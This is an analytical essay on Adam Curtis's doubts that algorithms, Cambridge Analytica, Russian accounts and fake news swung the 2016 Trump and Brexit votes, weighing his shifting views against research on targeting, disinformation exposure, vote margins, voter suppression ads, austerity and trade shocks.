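# Adam Curtis's skepticism about claims that algorithms and disinformation manipulated voters

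## What Curtis argued, and how his view changed

Adam Curtis (born 1955) is a British journalist who makes long BBC films about what happens when ideas get mixed up with power. Almost all the footage comes from the BBC's archive, and Curtis narrates it calmly over pop songs and pictures that often have no literal connection to his words. He made his name with series such as *The Century of the Self* (2002), a history of individualism and of how the public relations industry learned to manage it. He makes most of his argument about voters and manipulation in two later works. *HyperNormalisation* (2016) compares the fake normality of the late Soviet Union with the West's own. *Can't Get You Out of My Head* (2021) is an eight-hour series about why an age of individualism left people anxious and politics stuck.

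In June 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union, and in November the United States elected Donald Trump. Many people who hated both results came to blame manipulation by Russian hackers and fake accounts, by "fake news" (invented stories presented as journalism), and above all by Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Trump's campaign. The company had obtained Facebook data on millions of people. It promised psychographic profiling (estimating personality traits from such data) and microtargeting (sending different political messages to small groups or individuals). Christopher Wylie, a former insider, recalls in a memoir from Profile Books that he answered yes when asked in Congress whether the data was used to sway American voters. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr (2019), in the talk *Facebook's role in Brexit*, traced the British result to misleading Facebook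 ads aimed at persuadable voters.

### The four premises

Curtis thinks the claim that algorithms and disinformation manipulated voters is mostly wrong, and that believing it did harm. He made his argument piecemeal in interviews, most of them from the weeks around the release of *Can't Get You Out of My Head* in February 2021. It can be reconstructed as four premises.

1. Data-driven targeting does not work as its sellers say. In February 2021 Curtis told TIME that people in advertising had begun to doubt "Google's magic ability to target people", and brought up an experiment in which eBay stopped advertising on Google in part of North America and lost no sales. The same month he suggested to Michael Brooks, in *What Does The Future Hold?*, that precise targeting "might in itself be a bit of a con".

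2. Neither Russia nor false stories "gave" voters Trump or Brexit. In the BFI's *Culture is a smokescreen* (2021), Curtis described liberals "retreating into what I think are conspiracy theories", in which the other side's voters were the dupes of Vladimir Putin or of Cambridge Analytica. In AnOther's *Adam Curtis on Our Troubled Times, TikTok and Taking Back the Internet*, also from February 2021, he put the belief that Putin gave America Trump next to QAnon, the conspiracy theory popular with some of Trump's own supporters.

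3. People voted as they did because they were angry, and with reason. Curtis told TIME in 2021 that the response to the 2008 banking crisis produced both votes, because people lower down saw that they were paying for the corruption of the rich. An opposition party with any sense, he thought, would have gone to Trump's voters and said: "in a way, you're right. But you voted for the wrong person."

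4. The manipulation story let opponents avoid that anger and offer no alternative. Curtis told AnOther that people shocked by the two votes imagined dark theories about Putin when they could have faced the fact that their society was in bad shape and done something about it. In VICE's *Charlie Brooker in Conversation with Adam Curtis*, published the day the series came out, he blamed the lack of any better vision of the future partly on people who kept picturing themselves as "weak, manipulable individuals".

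In these statements Curtis names Putin and Cambridge Analytica but says little about fake news. Extending his denial to fake news is reasonable, since that worry also assumes that someone swayed voters by putting a message in front of them, but it goes beyond what he said.

Curtis complained to Brooks that "conspiracy theory" had become shorthand for anyone who challenges the mainstream, and he denied ever having put forward a conspiracy theory in a film. Yet in the same round of interviews he used the term for the worries about Putin and Cambridge Analytica. By his own reasoning, calling those worries a conspiracy theory doesn't show that they are wrong. The label also lumps together the claim that Russia interfered, which is true, and the much stronger claim that the interference decided the election.

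Curtis's premises also depend on each other less than his delivery suggests. Even if psychographic profiling is worthless, Russian hackers could have changed votes without targeting anyone, such as by getting stolen emails into the newspapers. Even if voters were justifiably angry, a well-placed lie could have influenced whom they blamed. In a close election, a tiny persuasion effect (the average change in attitude or vote that a message causes, measured against people who did not receive it) could decide the winner even if anger explained nearly everything else about the result. Curtis is almost always asking why so many people voted for Trump, while the people worried about Cambridge Analytica were often asking why Trump won, and those questions can have different answers.

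Of Curtis's claims, the charge of avoidance depends least on the others. Liberals could have used manipulation as an excuse even if some of it had worked, just as a losing football team can blame a referee who really did make a bad call. Evidence for the charge would have to come from what liberals did after they lost.

### From the bubble to "overblown hysteria"

Five years earlier, Curtis sounded much more worried about the technology. *HyperNormalisation* came out in October 2016, a few weeks before the American vote. In The Register's *Hypernormalisation*, an interview from that month, he discussed ELIZA, an early chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built as a parody of a psychotherapist. It repeated back whatever people typed, and they loved it. Curtis saw this as an early picture of social media, where users feel safe because they see themselves reflected. He said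 Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, could now work out how to "give you people like you", and that this made people weaker and unsure what to do when they left the bubble.

In that picture, Facebook's feed algorithm, the software that decides which posts a user sees and in what order, does harm by hiding the people whom a political movement would need to persuade, not by converting anybody. Curtis was complaining about a left that had lost touch with everyone else. He made much the same complaint in 2021, though he blamed something else then.

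Curtis made his strongest claims about the power of algorithms in International Times' *Adam Curtis Interview*, a conversation with the magazine publisher Jefferson Hack. The interview is undated, but it follows Trump's election and Hack wonders what 2018 will be like, so it probably took place in late 2016 or 2017. Curtis said that politicians can no more get individualists to join something than a farmer can herd piglets. Facebook, he argued, solved this by gathering the piglets together and letting each one still feel free, while its code treats them all as sheep. Users believe they are expressing themselves, but they are being "ruthlessly managed". He added that the system increasingly encourages anger because angry people keep using it.

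Within about a year of the 2016 US election, Curtis was explaining the votes for Brexit and Trump as acts of anger rather than obedience. He said people were bored with the repetition of life online and wanted a story, and that Brexit and Trump were a way to break out: "they were given a button that said 'fuck off' and they pressed it". He was also already scornful of liberals who blamed stupid voters. At the time, he still thought Facebook was enormously effective at managing people. He later dropped a good part of that belief, but his view of the voters hardly changed.

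Curtis's tone also shifted on Russia. *HyperNormalisation* gave a large part to Vladislav Surkov, an adviser to Putin, whom The Register's reporter called the film's "apparent master media manipulator". Curtis told Hack that Surkov buys up political parties and has them pose as the opposition, which splits the opposition vote and keeps Putin in power. Surkov then tells everyone about it, Curtis said, so ordinary Russians can't know whether any given party is real. Curtis thought this was the brilliant part because it really does mess with people's heads.

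Surkov's trick, as Curtis tells it, depends on owning the parties and the state, and Curtis described it working on Russians. The opening narration of *HyperNormalisation*, which Todd Scarth quotes in *Adam Curtis' Spooky Carnival*, lists Putin with suicide bombs, refugees, Trump and Brexit as one more extraordinary event that "those in control" cannot deal with, not as the cause of Western troubles. Still, a viewer who learned about Surkov in October 2016 might understandably have used him to explain Trump's victory in November. MUBI's *All Eyez on Me*, an essay on the two films, lists "non-linear warfare" among the themes of *HyperNormalisation* and judges that in hindsight the film was really about Trump. By February 2021 Curtis was no longer awed. He told Gavin Jacobson of the New Statesman that the rulers of Russia and China had no idea about the future either, and "aren't as powerful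 as we think".

In the BFI interview, Curtis recalled that about 18 months into "the regimes of Brexit and Donald Trump", he began to puzzle over the opposition's retreat into theories about Putin and Cambridge Analytica. That would place the change in his view at the end of 2017, counting from the referendum, or in the summer of 2018, counting from Trump's inauguration. The big newspaper revelations about Cambridge Analytica appeared between those dates, in March 2018. However, Curtis may remember the change as neater than it was, and the surviving statements from the time are vaguer.

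In February 2018, in *Dancing and cibernetics*, a recording for the radio station of the Reina Sofía museum in Madrid, Curtis was still mainly describing what machines do to their users. They match what a person did yesterday with millions of others who did the same, and supply more of it tomorrow, so that everyone lives with "the ghost of your own past". But he also said that people become entranced by the machines they build and treat them as magic, which is a step towards doubting the machines' power. In an interview with The Economist later in 2018, Curtis described liberal journalism as locked in a theatre with pantomime villains while real power carried on outside, according to *Hypernormalization*, a reader's set of notes on the interview.

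In January 2019, Curtis raised the idea that a dark story can serve as an excuse. *Adam Curtis and Vice director Adam McKay on how Dick Cheney masterminded...* (MacInnes, 2019) records a conversation between the two men for The Guardian. Curtis remarked that everyone now believed in conspiracy theories, and wondered whether this was "a defence mechanism against actually doing something" to improve the world. He did not mention Russia or Cambridge Analytica. McKay, who went on to describe a relative's belief that a school shooting was invented, seems to have taken the remark quite generally. Curtis was by then working on the seventh part of a new series, with the working title *What Is It That Is Coming?*, and presumably already had much of the material that reached the screen in 2021.

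By the start of 2019, Curtis was already criticizing the losing side in general terms, and by February 2021 he was repeatedly criticizing them in interviews for blaming Putin and Cambridge Analytica. His doubt about whether targeted advertising works at all first appears in his 2021 statements. It must be somewhat older, since he told TIME that he had cut the eBay story from the film because it was too complicated.

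In *Can't Get You Out of My Head*, a July 2021 interview for the magazine CounterPunch, Robert Niemi told Curtis that the new series seemed to contradict the old ones about computers taking over people's lives. Curtis agreed that he was saying something different from before, and said the paranoia about social media manipulation had become "overblown hysteria". He described himself as a journalist who changes his responses as he finds things out, and admitted to having no consistency. He also said he was knowingly turning against the people most likely to watch his films. That could be a sign of sincerity, though a professional provocateur also has reasons to annoy his audience.

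The 2021 series spends little time on Cambridge Analytica. TIME's interviewer said it presented the company as less influential than it boasted, and as using a model common to the whole advertising and political influence business. Curtis accepted this summary. He told AnOther that in the sixth and final film he tried to show how people of every class fell into "strange, weird, dark stories" once nobody in power could explain Trump or Brexit to them.

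### Weak targeting, strong emotions

Curtis still had one criticism of the platforms. In Prospect's *How Adam Curtis gets into your head* (2021), he accused social media companies of profiting from "high-arousal emotions". He told AnOther that anger, suspicion and outrage keep people online longer, so the companies have an interest in promoting whatever provokes them. "We are the drug," he said. This seems inconsistent with his view that the same companies cannot tell which individuals will respond to an advertisement.

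Much of the oddness goes away because a company could be very good at holding attention and still be hopeless at changing votes. To keep people scrolling, a feed algorithm needs only data on which kinds of post hold attention on average, and it gets feedback within seconds. It doesn't need a theory of anyone's personality. To change a vote, a campaign has to find the people who might switch, work out what would switch them, and hope that the effect lasts until polling day. Because the ballot is secret, the campaign can't see whether any of it worked.

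Curtis's own account of how algorithms work also implies that they don't turn Clinton voters into Trump voters, because they serve wants people already have. In 2018 he complained that the machines give people more of what they wanted yesterday. In 2021 he told TIME that advertisers who trust Google are "targeting somebody with something they're already going to buy". The mechanism is sinister in the 2018 version, because it shuts people in with their old selves, but by 2021 it is a bit of a joke, because the advertiser pays for a sale that would have happened anyway.

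In the Prospect interview, Curtis claimed that an all-pervasive system of data harvesting controls the age, with algorithms determining behaviour. This is harder to reconcile with his skepticism. In the same month, he told the New Statesman that Big Data had been "completely useless" in the pandemic. His best defence is a comparison he drew for Prospect with British India. The empire collected records on a vast population that its few officials feared and did not understand. Its all-knowing administration was a myth, but it still ruled. A data system can likewise hold poor information about people and still shape their lives, if governments and companies act on its output. But "determining our behaviour" is then far too strong, and close to the belief he mocks in others.

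The main problem with Curtis's skepticism is his own account of anger. He says that people voted for Trump and Brexit because they were angry, and that the platforms make people angrier for profit. If both claims are true, the platforms may have helped to produce those votes without Putin, psychographic profiling or any intention to elect anyone. That would be manipulation of a sort, and Curtis's case against Cambridge Analytica does not address it.

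Curtis replies that the anger came first, from the banking crisis and the austerity that followed, and that the platforms fed on it. When TIME's interviewer pressed him on the attention economy, he was "a bit suspicious" of that explanation and pointed out that newspaper readership had begun to collapse in the early 1990s, before the internet mattered much. He told AnOther that a lot of what people feel comes from the society around them. All of this is plausible, but it leaves open how much anger the platforms added. The voters' reasons for being angry would be good ones either way, but he can treat the algorithms as a distraction from explaining the vote only if the platforms added little.

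## Whether targeting and false news changed votes in 2016

### What Cambridge Analytica had

Cambridge Analytica was the trading name of SCL, a British group of companies. It got its Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic whose personality quiz app had about 300,000 users. The app also collected data about those users' friends, so it covered up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Kogan used quiz answers and Facebook "likes" to predict the personality traits of users and their friends, and supplied the company with data on roughly 30 million American voters.

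As Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky recount in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting...* (2024), the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, was boasting by the summer of 2016 that it could swing voters by playing on their psychological vulnerabilities. In its marketing material, the company claimed to have "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, seized the company's computers and tried to reconstruct what it had done. The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported the results to Parliament in a letter of 2 October 2020. The ICO (2020) found that the 5,000 figure was probably exaggerated. The company had bought most of its data from commercial suppliers, and its modelling relied mainly on free, widely used software libraries. Its models had some success at predicting the traits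 of people whose data had trained them, but Denham thought they were probably much less accurate for other people. Some of the company's own staff doubted the predictions and worried about what their bosses were telling the public.

Information Commissioner Elizabeth Denham suspected that some of the Kogan data was used in the 2016 presidential campaign, but investigators could not establish which data, if any, went into which advertisements. The New York Times reported in March 2017 that Cambridge Analytica executives conceded they never used psychographic profiling for Trump. Denham's office did find signs that the company had applied similar personality models to Republican Party data, so the executives' account may be incomplete.

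Denham was firmer about Brexit. Kogan's data covered American voters, so it could not have been used in the referendum campaign. The company did a little work on membership data from UKIP, the anti-EU party, but this led to nothing further. Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, instead used AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that had built software and placed ads for SCL. That connection probably explains some of the confusion over who worked for Vote Leave. As late as 2024, Simchon and colleagues wrote that Cambridge Analytica was involved in the campaign.

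Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) criticized pro-Brexit figures for treating a letter of limited scope as a general acquittal. The criticism is fair, since the same investigation had led to fines for both Vote Leave and Leave.EU. More importantly, a data regulator can establish what data a company held and how it processed it, but not whether the resulting ads changed anyone's mind. Denham had acknowledged two years earlier that "we may never know" whether people were unknowingly influenced in either vote (Society for Computers and Law, *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics in Political Campaigns*, 2018).

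### Does matching ads to personality work?

The best evidence for psychographic profiling comes from ads for makeup and phone games. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook doesn't let advertisers select introverts, so the researchers chose people who had liked pages that introverts tend to like, such as the science fiction series *Stargate*. In the largest campaign, for a beauty retailer, they showed ads designed for extraverts and ads designed for introverts to women of both types. Women who saw the matching ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as those who saw the mismatched one. For a crossword app, matched ads produced 1.31 times as many installations as mismatched ads.

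In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that these were not properly randomized experiments. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software then selects who within it sees each ad, favouring people it predicts will respond. The two ads may therefore have reached different sorts of women within the same audience. If so, part of the 1.54 reflects Facebook's selection of likely buyers rather than the effect of a matching message.

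Even if the result is sound, the effect is small in absolute terms. The matched beauty ads produced 238 purchases among about 1.58 million people, and the mismatched ones 152 among about 1.55 million, a difference of roughly five purchases for every 100,000 people reached. That rate should not be applied to votes, because people rarely buy makeup from an ad. But almost everyone in both groups bought nothing, even though "50% more purchases" sounds like mass persuasion.

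Ben Tappin and four colleagues tested political microtargeting more directly in 2023. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (2023), they showed more than 23,000 survey participants various video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income, and recorded which ads persuaded which kinds of people. They then trained a model to choose ads for over 5,000 new participants. Choosing by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the ad that did best overall. Using more characteristics, up to four, brought no further gain.

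This result weakens the case for collecting thousands of data points per voter. American campaigns already have a good idea of voters' parties from registration records, so a stolen personality profile would help only if it improved on that information, and extra detail added nothing in this experiment. However, the researchers did not test personality profiles, and they measured support for policies in a survey, where people watch the ad they are given. The advantage of targeting also varied a lot between the two issues.

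Campaigns can also improve their ads by testing many and keeping the best. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 such tests, covering 617 ads from American campaigns in 2018 and 2020. Some ads worked better than others, but general theories about what makes an ad persuasive were poor at predicting which. Curtis's phrase "a bit of a con" fits the psychological product Nix was selling, but it is too sweeping for targeting in general, because sending different ads to Democrats and Republicans probably helps a little.

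### The eBay experiment

The eBay experiment that Curtis cited against targeting comes from work that Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis did at the company and published in the journal *Econometrica* in 2015.

They began in 2012 with searches that included the word "eBay". When the company stopped paying for ads on those searches at two of Google's rivals, nearly all the visitors who would have clicked the ads clicked the free link underneath instead. This is unsurprising, since people who type "eBay" already intend to go there. A harder test was whether ads mattered for product searches, such as those for a particular guitar. For about two months, eBay switched off its Google ads for these searches in roughly 30% of American media markets and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. The difference was under 1%, too small to distinguish from chance.

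Curtis remembered the main result correctly but left out that the ads brought in new customers and people who rarely used eBay. The ads had no measurable effect on frequent buyers, who made most of the clicks. Because eBay paid for each click, the ads lost money on average.

The experiment also tested something quite different from Cambridge Analytica's product. Search ads are matched to the words a person has just typed, not to a profile of their personality, and voters don't search for a candidate the way shoppers search for a guitar. But a campaign that advertises to its own supporters can make the same mistake as eBay, by counting people who would have voted for its candidate anyway as people it persuaded. Voters who pay little attention and have no settled preference are similar to eBay's occasional customers. eBay could judge its ads a failure because they cost more than they earned,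 but a campaign doesn't need to make a profit on each vote, so an effect too small to be worthwhile for eBay could be enough to win Michigan.

### Russian accounts and invented stories

The Internet Research Agency, a company closely tied to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and asked them afterwards how they had voted. They also collected the posts from every account these people followed, to count how many Russian posts appeared in each person's feed.

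Researchers estimated that the Russian posts may have reached 32 million Americans over eight months, but 1% of the users in the sample accounted for 70% of the exposure. In the last month of the campaign, users' feeds contained an average of about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organizations and 35 from politicians, though the typical user had none. People who called themselves strong Republicans, few of whom needed to be persuaded to vote for Trump, received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did.

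The researchers found that people with more exposure had not moved towards Trump, either in their views on eight issues or in their votes. The best estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

These numbers are less conclusive for issues than for votes. For nearly all the issue outcomes, Eady and colleagues could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but they cite a large experiment on targeted issue ads that found an effect of about 0.01. The study could therefore have missed an effect many times larger than that of a typical ad. Exposure wasn't random, and the data record only what appeared in a feed, not what anyone read. The study also didn't cover Facebook or Instagram, where the same company was active. The researchers suggested that the campaign's largest effect may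 have been to convince Americans that it had worked.

Exposure to fake news was similarly lopsided. Andrew Guess, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2020) combined a survey with records of the websites people visited around the 2016 election. They found that about 44% of Americans visited at least one untrustworthy site, but such sites made up only about 6% of the average person's news reading. The heaviest readers were mostly Trump supporters who already had very conservative reading habits. Nir Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources on the platform.

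Stories with that audience seem unlikely to have moved many people from Clinton to Trump. They might have made existing supporters more eager to vote, but these exposure figures can't show whether they did. Still, the evidence supports Curtis's view that false stories and fake accounts did not create Trump's following.

### The hacked emails

Russia also reached voters who didn't follow its fake accounts. Its military intelligence agency stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, who chaired Clinton's campaign. WikiLeaks began publishing Podesta's emails on 7 October 2016, within an hour of the release of a recording in which Trump boasted about groping women. It published more almost daily until the election.

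In *Cyberwar* (2018), Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, argues that Russian help probably elected Trump. Coverage of the stolen emails is central to her case. In her account, the leaks gave reporters unflattering stories about Clinton in the final month, and moderators used leaked material for questions in the last two debates. Decades of research suggest that heavy coverage of a subject can change how voters judge a candidate, and the election was close enough for a modest change to matter.

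Exposure studies like the one on Twitter cannot test whether news coverage of the emails changed votes. They compare people who saw more Russian material with people who saw less, but both groups heard about the emails on the evening news. If that coverage lowered Clinton's support by one point in both groups, the comparison would show no effect.

The weakness of Jamieson's argument is that nobody can observe how the election would have gone without the leaks. Reporters might have filled the space with other stories that hurt Clinton, who was already in trouble over her use of a private email server. The FBI director also announced on 28 October, in the middle of the same period, that he was looking at new emails from that case, and the effect of his announcement is very difficult to separate from that of the leaks. Jamieson herself claims only that the leaks probably had an effect, based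 on a plausible mechanism and the narrow election result, without measuring how many votes changed.

The leaks are still a serious problem for anyone who dismisses the whole Russia story. The emails were mostly genuine, so research on fake news does not cover them, and professional journalists spread them furthest. Jamieson asked in PBS's *Why this author says it's highly probable Russian interference swung the 2016 election* (2018) whether news organizations would behave differently next time. Curtis's remarks about Putin don't address the leaks or the news coverage of them.

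### How small an effect could have decided it

The number of votes a message changes is the number of people it reaches times the share who switch. Trump won the presidency by carrying Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined 78,000 votes out of about 13.9 million. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so about 39,000 switches, or 0.28% of voters, would have erased the combined margin.

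But states choose presidents separately, and Clinton needed all three.

| State | Trump's margin | Votes cast | Switches needed | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 10,704 | 4.8 million | 5,353 | 0.11% |
| Pennsylvania | 44,292 | 6.2 million | 22,147 | 0.36% |
| Wisconsin | 22,748 | 3.0 million | 11,375 | 0.38% |

If 0.28% of voters in every state had switched to Clinton, she would have won Michigan but still lost the election. To win, she would have needed at least 0.38% to switch in every state.

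Eady and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of campaign ad experiments whose best estimate was a 0.7-point effect on vote choice, too small to distinguish from zero. If an effect of that size was real and lasted until polling day, an ad would have needed to reach about 55% of Wisconsin's voters to change the result there. An effect that a political scientist could correctly call minimal could therefore still have decided the presidency.

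The same calculation suggests that Russian posts on Twitter were unlikely to have decided the election on their own. Suppose they had the most favourable effect for Trump within the interval, 0.78 points. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so if Twitter users voted at the usual rate, that comes to 0.16% of all voters. This would have been enough for Michigan but less than half of what Wisconsin required. The posts could have mattered more if their effects were concentrated in the decisive states.

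Leave won the Brexit referendum by 1.27 million votes out of 33.6 million, so about 635,000 people, or 1.9% of voters, would have had to switch sides to change the result. That is five times the share needed in Wisconsin, so Curtis's denial is considerably more likely to be right about Britain than about the United States.

In the US, an effect of 0.38% would have been enough to change the result, so many things could have been decisive, including where Clinton chose to hold rallies. Even if targeting or false news were proven to have had an effect of that size, nearly all of Trump's 63 million votes would remain unexplained.

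### Discouraging Black voters

One of the gravest charges against Cambridge Analytica is that it helped the Trump campaign try to keep people from voting, which would not require changing their preferences. In September 2020 Channel 4 News reported on a leaked campaign database that the company's staff had worked on. The database placed 3.5 million Black Americans in a group labelled "Deterrence", which suggests that the campaign hoped they would stay at home. The campaign denied targeting them this way, and the database did not show which ads they had received.

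When a Clinton supporter stays at home, Clinton loses one vote and Trump gains none, so it takes twice as many abstentions as switches to Trump to change the margin by the same amount. But discouraging a lukewarm supporter from voting may be easier than converting them.

*Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that discouraging people from voting worked. Kim and colleagues recorded the ads that 10,441 people saw online in the six weeks before the 2016 election, then looked up whether each person had voted. The voter suppression ads carried messages such as "Boycott the Election" and came from groups that had not registered with the election authorities. The study does not tie these ads to Cambridge Analytica. Nonwhite people in the contested states got four times as many of them as white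 people there, according to UW–Madison's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities* (2026). Kim and colleagues associated exposure with a 1.9% drop in turnout, which they equate to 4.7 million votes.

The targeting is well documented, but its effect on turnout is much less certain. Nobody assigned the ads at random, and Young Mie Kim told Wisconsin Public Radio that the groups targeted Democrats who disliked their candidate or distrusted politics. Such people were already less likely to vote. The total of 4.7 million is about 1.9% of *all* American adults, so it is correct only if the drop in turnout is an average over all adults, including those who never saw an ad. The study's most dramatic figure, a 14.2% gap in turnout, compares exposed nonwhite voters in contested states with unexposed white voters elsewhere, and those groups differ in much more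 than their exposure to the ads.

Randomized tests have found much smaller effects. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied an eight-month online campaign against Trump in 2020 that covered two million voters in five contested states. The campaign lowered turnout by 0.3 percentage points among people who leaned towards Trump, a change that could be due to chance, and raised it by 0.4 points among those who leaned towards Biden. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks and detected no effect on turnout.

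Neither team tested ads that told Black voters to boycott an election, and such messages may work differently from ordinary campaigning. An effect as large as the one Kim and colleagues report would be surprising, but a much smaller one could have kept enough people from voting to decide Wisconsin, where the margin was 22,748 votes.

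## Whether anger explains the votes, and whether the panic hid it

Curtis needs separate evidence for his claim that people voted out of anger at the rich in 2016 and for his claim that liberals talked about manipulation to avoid hearing about that anger. Neither would follow even if no ad, fake account or stolen email had changed a single vote.

Curtis traces the anger back to the early 1990s. By then, he told TIME, people had become too individualistic to join parties or unions. He draws on the political scientist Peter Mair, who argued that politicians without a mass movement behind them stopped challenging unelected power and began managing the public on its behalf. In Curtis's account, when governments later made people lower down in society pay for the banking crisis, those people had no party to turn to, so they voted for Brexit and Trump in protest.

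If Curtis is right, the people and places that lost most should have moved furthest towards Leave and Trump.

### Benefit cuts and the Leave vote

In Britain there is good evidence that they did. In *Did austerity cause Brexit?*, Thiemo Fetzer summarizes his 2019 paper on the spending cuts that the Conservative-led coalition began in 2010. The cuts hit some places much harder than others. Researchers expected welfare changes to cost the average working-age adult about £440 a year nationally, £914 in Blackpool, a poor seaside town, and £177 in the City of London.

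Fetzer compared how UKIP's vote changed in districts hit hard by the cuts with how it changed in districts that lost less. He estimated that austerity raised UKIP's share by 3.5 to 11.9 percentage points. Since districts that voted heavily for UKIP also tended to vote Leave, he calculated that without the cuts Leave's 51.9% would have been at least 6 points lower, and Remain would have won comfortably.

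He also used surveys that followed the same people for years. Tenants who lost housing benefit because they had a spare bedroom fell behind on their rent and moved towards UKIP. People who lost benefits became more likely to say that public officials didn't care and that their vote made no difference. This is close to the anger Curtis describes, and it appeared after the cuts.

McKay and Bailey (2018), in *Brexit wasn't caused by austerity, and here's the proof*, object that Fetzer mostly measured support for UKIP, not for Leave. His largest estimates come from local elections, while the 2014 European election implies that austerity added only two to five points to the Leave vote. They also argue that after 2010 UKIP shifted from courting middle-class Conservatives to campaigning among poorer and less educated white voters, who may have agreed with it all along.

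Despite their headline, McKay and Bailey accept that two to five points could have changed the result. The figures for people whose own benefits fell are a bigger problem for Fetzer. These people were 7% more likely to favour Brexit, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. If the 7% means percentage points, they added roughly 0.7 points to Leave, and Remain needed 1.9. Austerity could have decided the referendum only if it also persuaded many people who lost no benefits to vote Leave, perhaps because they saw their town get worse.

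Fetzer (2019), in *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit*, replied that he had found no sign of UKIP aiming its local candidates at the worst-hit areas, though he admitted the data were imperfect. He also roughly estimated that, of Leave's 52 percentage points, about 35 came from lifelong opponents of EU membership and 6 to 11 from protest votes caused by austerity.

So even by Fetzer's estimate, austerity accounts for at most about a fifth of the Leave vote. Curtis may be right that the response to the banking crisis produced the result, but it doesn't explain most Leave votes. He also can't dismiss manipulation on the grounds that it leaves most votes unexplained and then accept austerity, which also leaves most of them unexplained. He can fairly say that the evidence for austerity is much better, and the estimated effect much larger, than anything researchers have found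 for Facebook ads.

### Chinese imports and the Trump vote

The best-known American evidence concerns trade. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and American towns that made competing goods lost jobs. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues measured how exposed each local labour market was to Chinese competition, based on the industries it started with. To separate this competition from changes in American demand, they used only the part of the increase in imports that came from China's growing capacity to export.

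Autor and colleagues then compared 3,107 counties. Between the 2000 and 2016 elections, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports moved about one percentage point further towards the Republican candidate than a county at the 25th. The estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency. They caution that this assumes trade affected the election only by shifting local vote shares.

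This supports an economic cause, but not quite the one Curtis names. The same counties had already shifted towards the Republican candidate, John McCain, by nearly as much in November 2008, when the banking crisis was only weeks old. If a grievance moved them, it began before the bailouts.

The rightward shifts also came mainly from white voters. In congressional elections, trade-exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while other trade-exposed areas became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Anger over lost jobs can't by itself explain why people who suffered the same kind of economic blow drew opposite political conclusions. Autor and colleagues suspect that hard times strengthen people's attachment to their ethnic group and that politicians then exploit this.

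### Hardship or status

County figures can't show which residents changed their minds. A county might lose its factory and move towards Trump because of residents who never worked at the factory. Diana Mutz (2018), in *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote*, therefore used a survey of the same Americans in October 2012 and October 2016.

Mutz found that people moved towards Trump when they came to see the Democratic candidate as further from their own views on trade, immigration and China, or became more favourable to some groups dominating others. People whose incomes fell or who lost jobs did not warm to the Republican candidate more than others did, which counts against the idea that hardship drove people to Trump. She concluded that white Americans, Christians and men were reacting to a threat to their status from a more diverse country and from the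 rise of powers like China.

The largest effect in Mutz's analysis came from trade, where the change in the candidates' positions raised the probability of voting for Trump by almost five percentage points. Mutz counted opposition to trade as a sign of status threat. Stephen Morgan reanalysed her data in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018) and counted it as an economic interest. Whether her study refutes Curtis therefore depends largely on why people dislike trade deals.

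Morgan began with a separate survey that Mutz had used to explain why Trump did so well among people without degrees. Among white respondents, Trump's support was 24 points higher for those without degrees, after allowing for factors such as age and income. The gap shrank to 7 points when Morgan accounted for economic interests, and to 1 point when he added views on immigration and foreign policy. Accounting for status threat alone also reduced it to about 1 point, and he judged the comparison between the two explanations "probably a tie".

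He also found weaknesses in the survey that followed people over time. Only 51 of its confirmed voters had switched parties, and 26 of those went from Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican candidate, to Clinton. Mutz's method estimates the effect of income using only people whose income changed. Someone who earned $22,000 in both years doesn't affect that estimate, yet a person stuck on a low wage is the kind of voter Curtis has in mind.

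But Morgan's own analysis gives the hardship theory little support. Economic variables explained 8.5% of the change in how people felt about the candidates, compared with 3.5% for status and immigration. However, a question about whether the national economy was improving explained 7.9% on its own, and people tend to answer it according to which party they support. Changes in household income explained 0.2%.

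Mutz (2018), in *Response to Morgan*, cited many studies in which people's views on trade and immigration had little to do with their own finances. People mostly judge trade by what it does to the country. That is a good reason to doubt that Trump's voters were protecting their own wages, but it doesn't show that they cared only about status. Someone with a secure job can be angry that the factory down the road closed. Political Violence at a Glance's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Status* (2018) argues that separating status from material interests is probably impossible.

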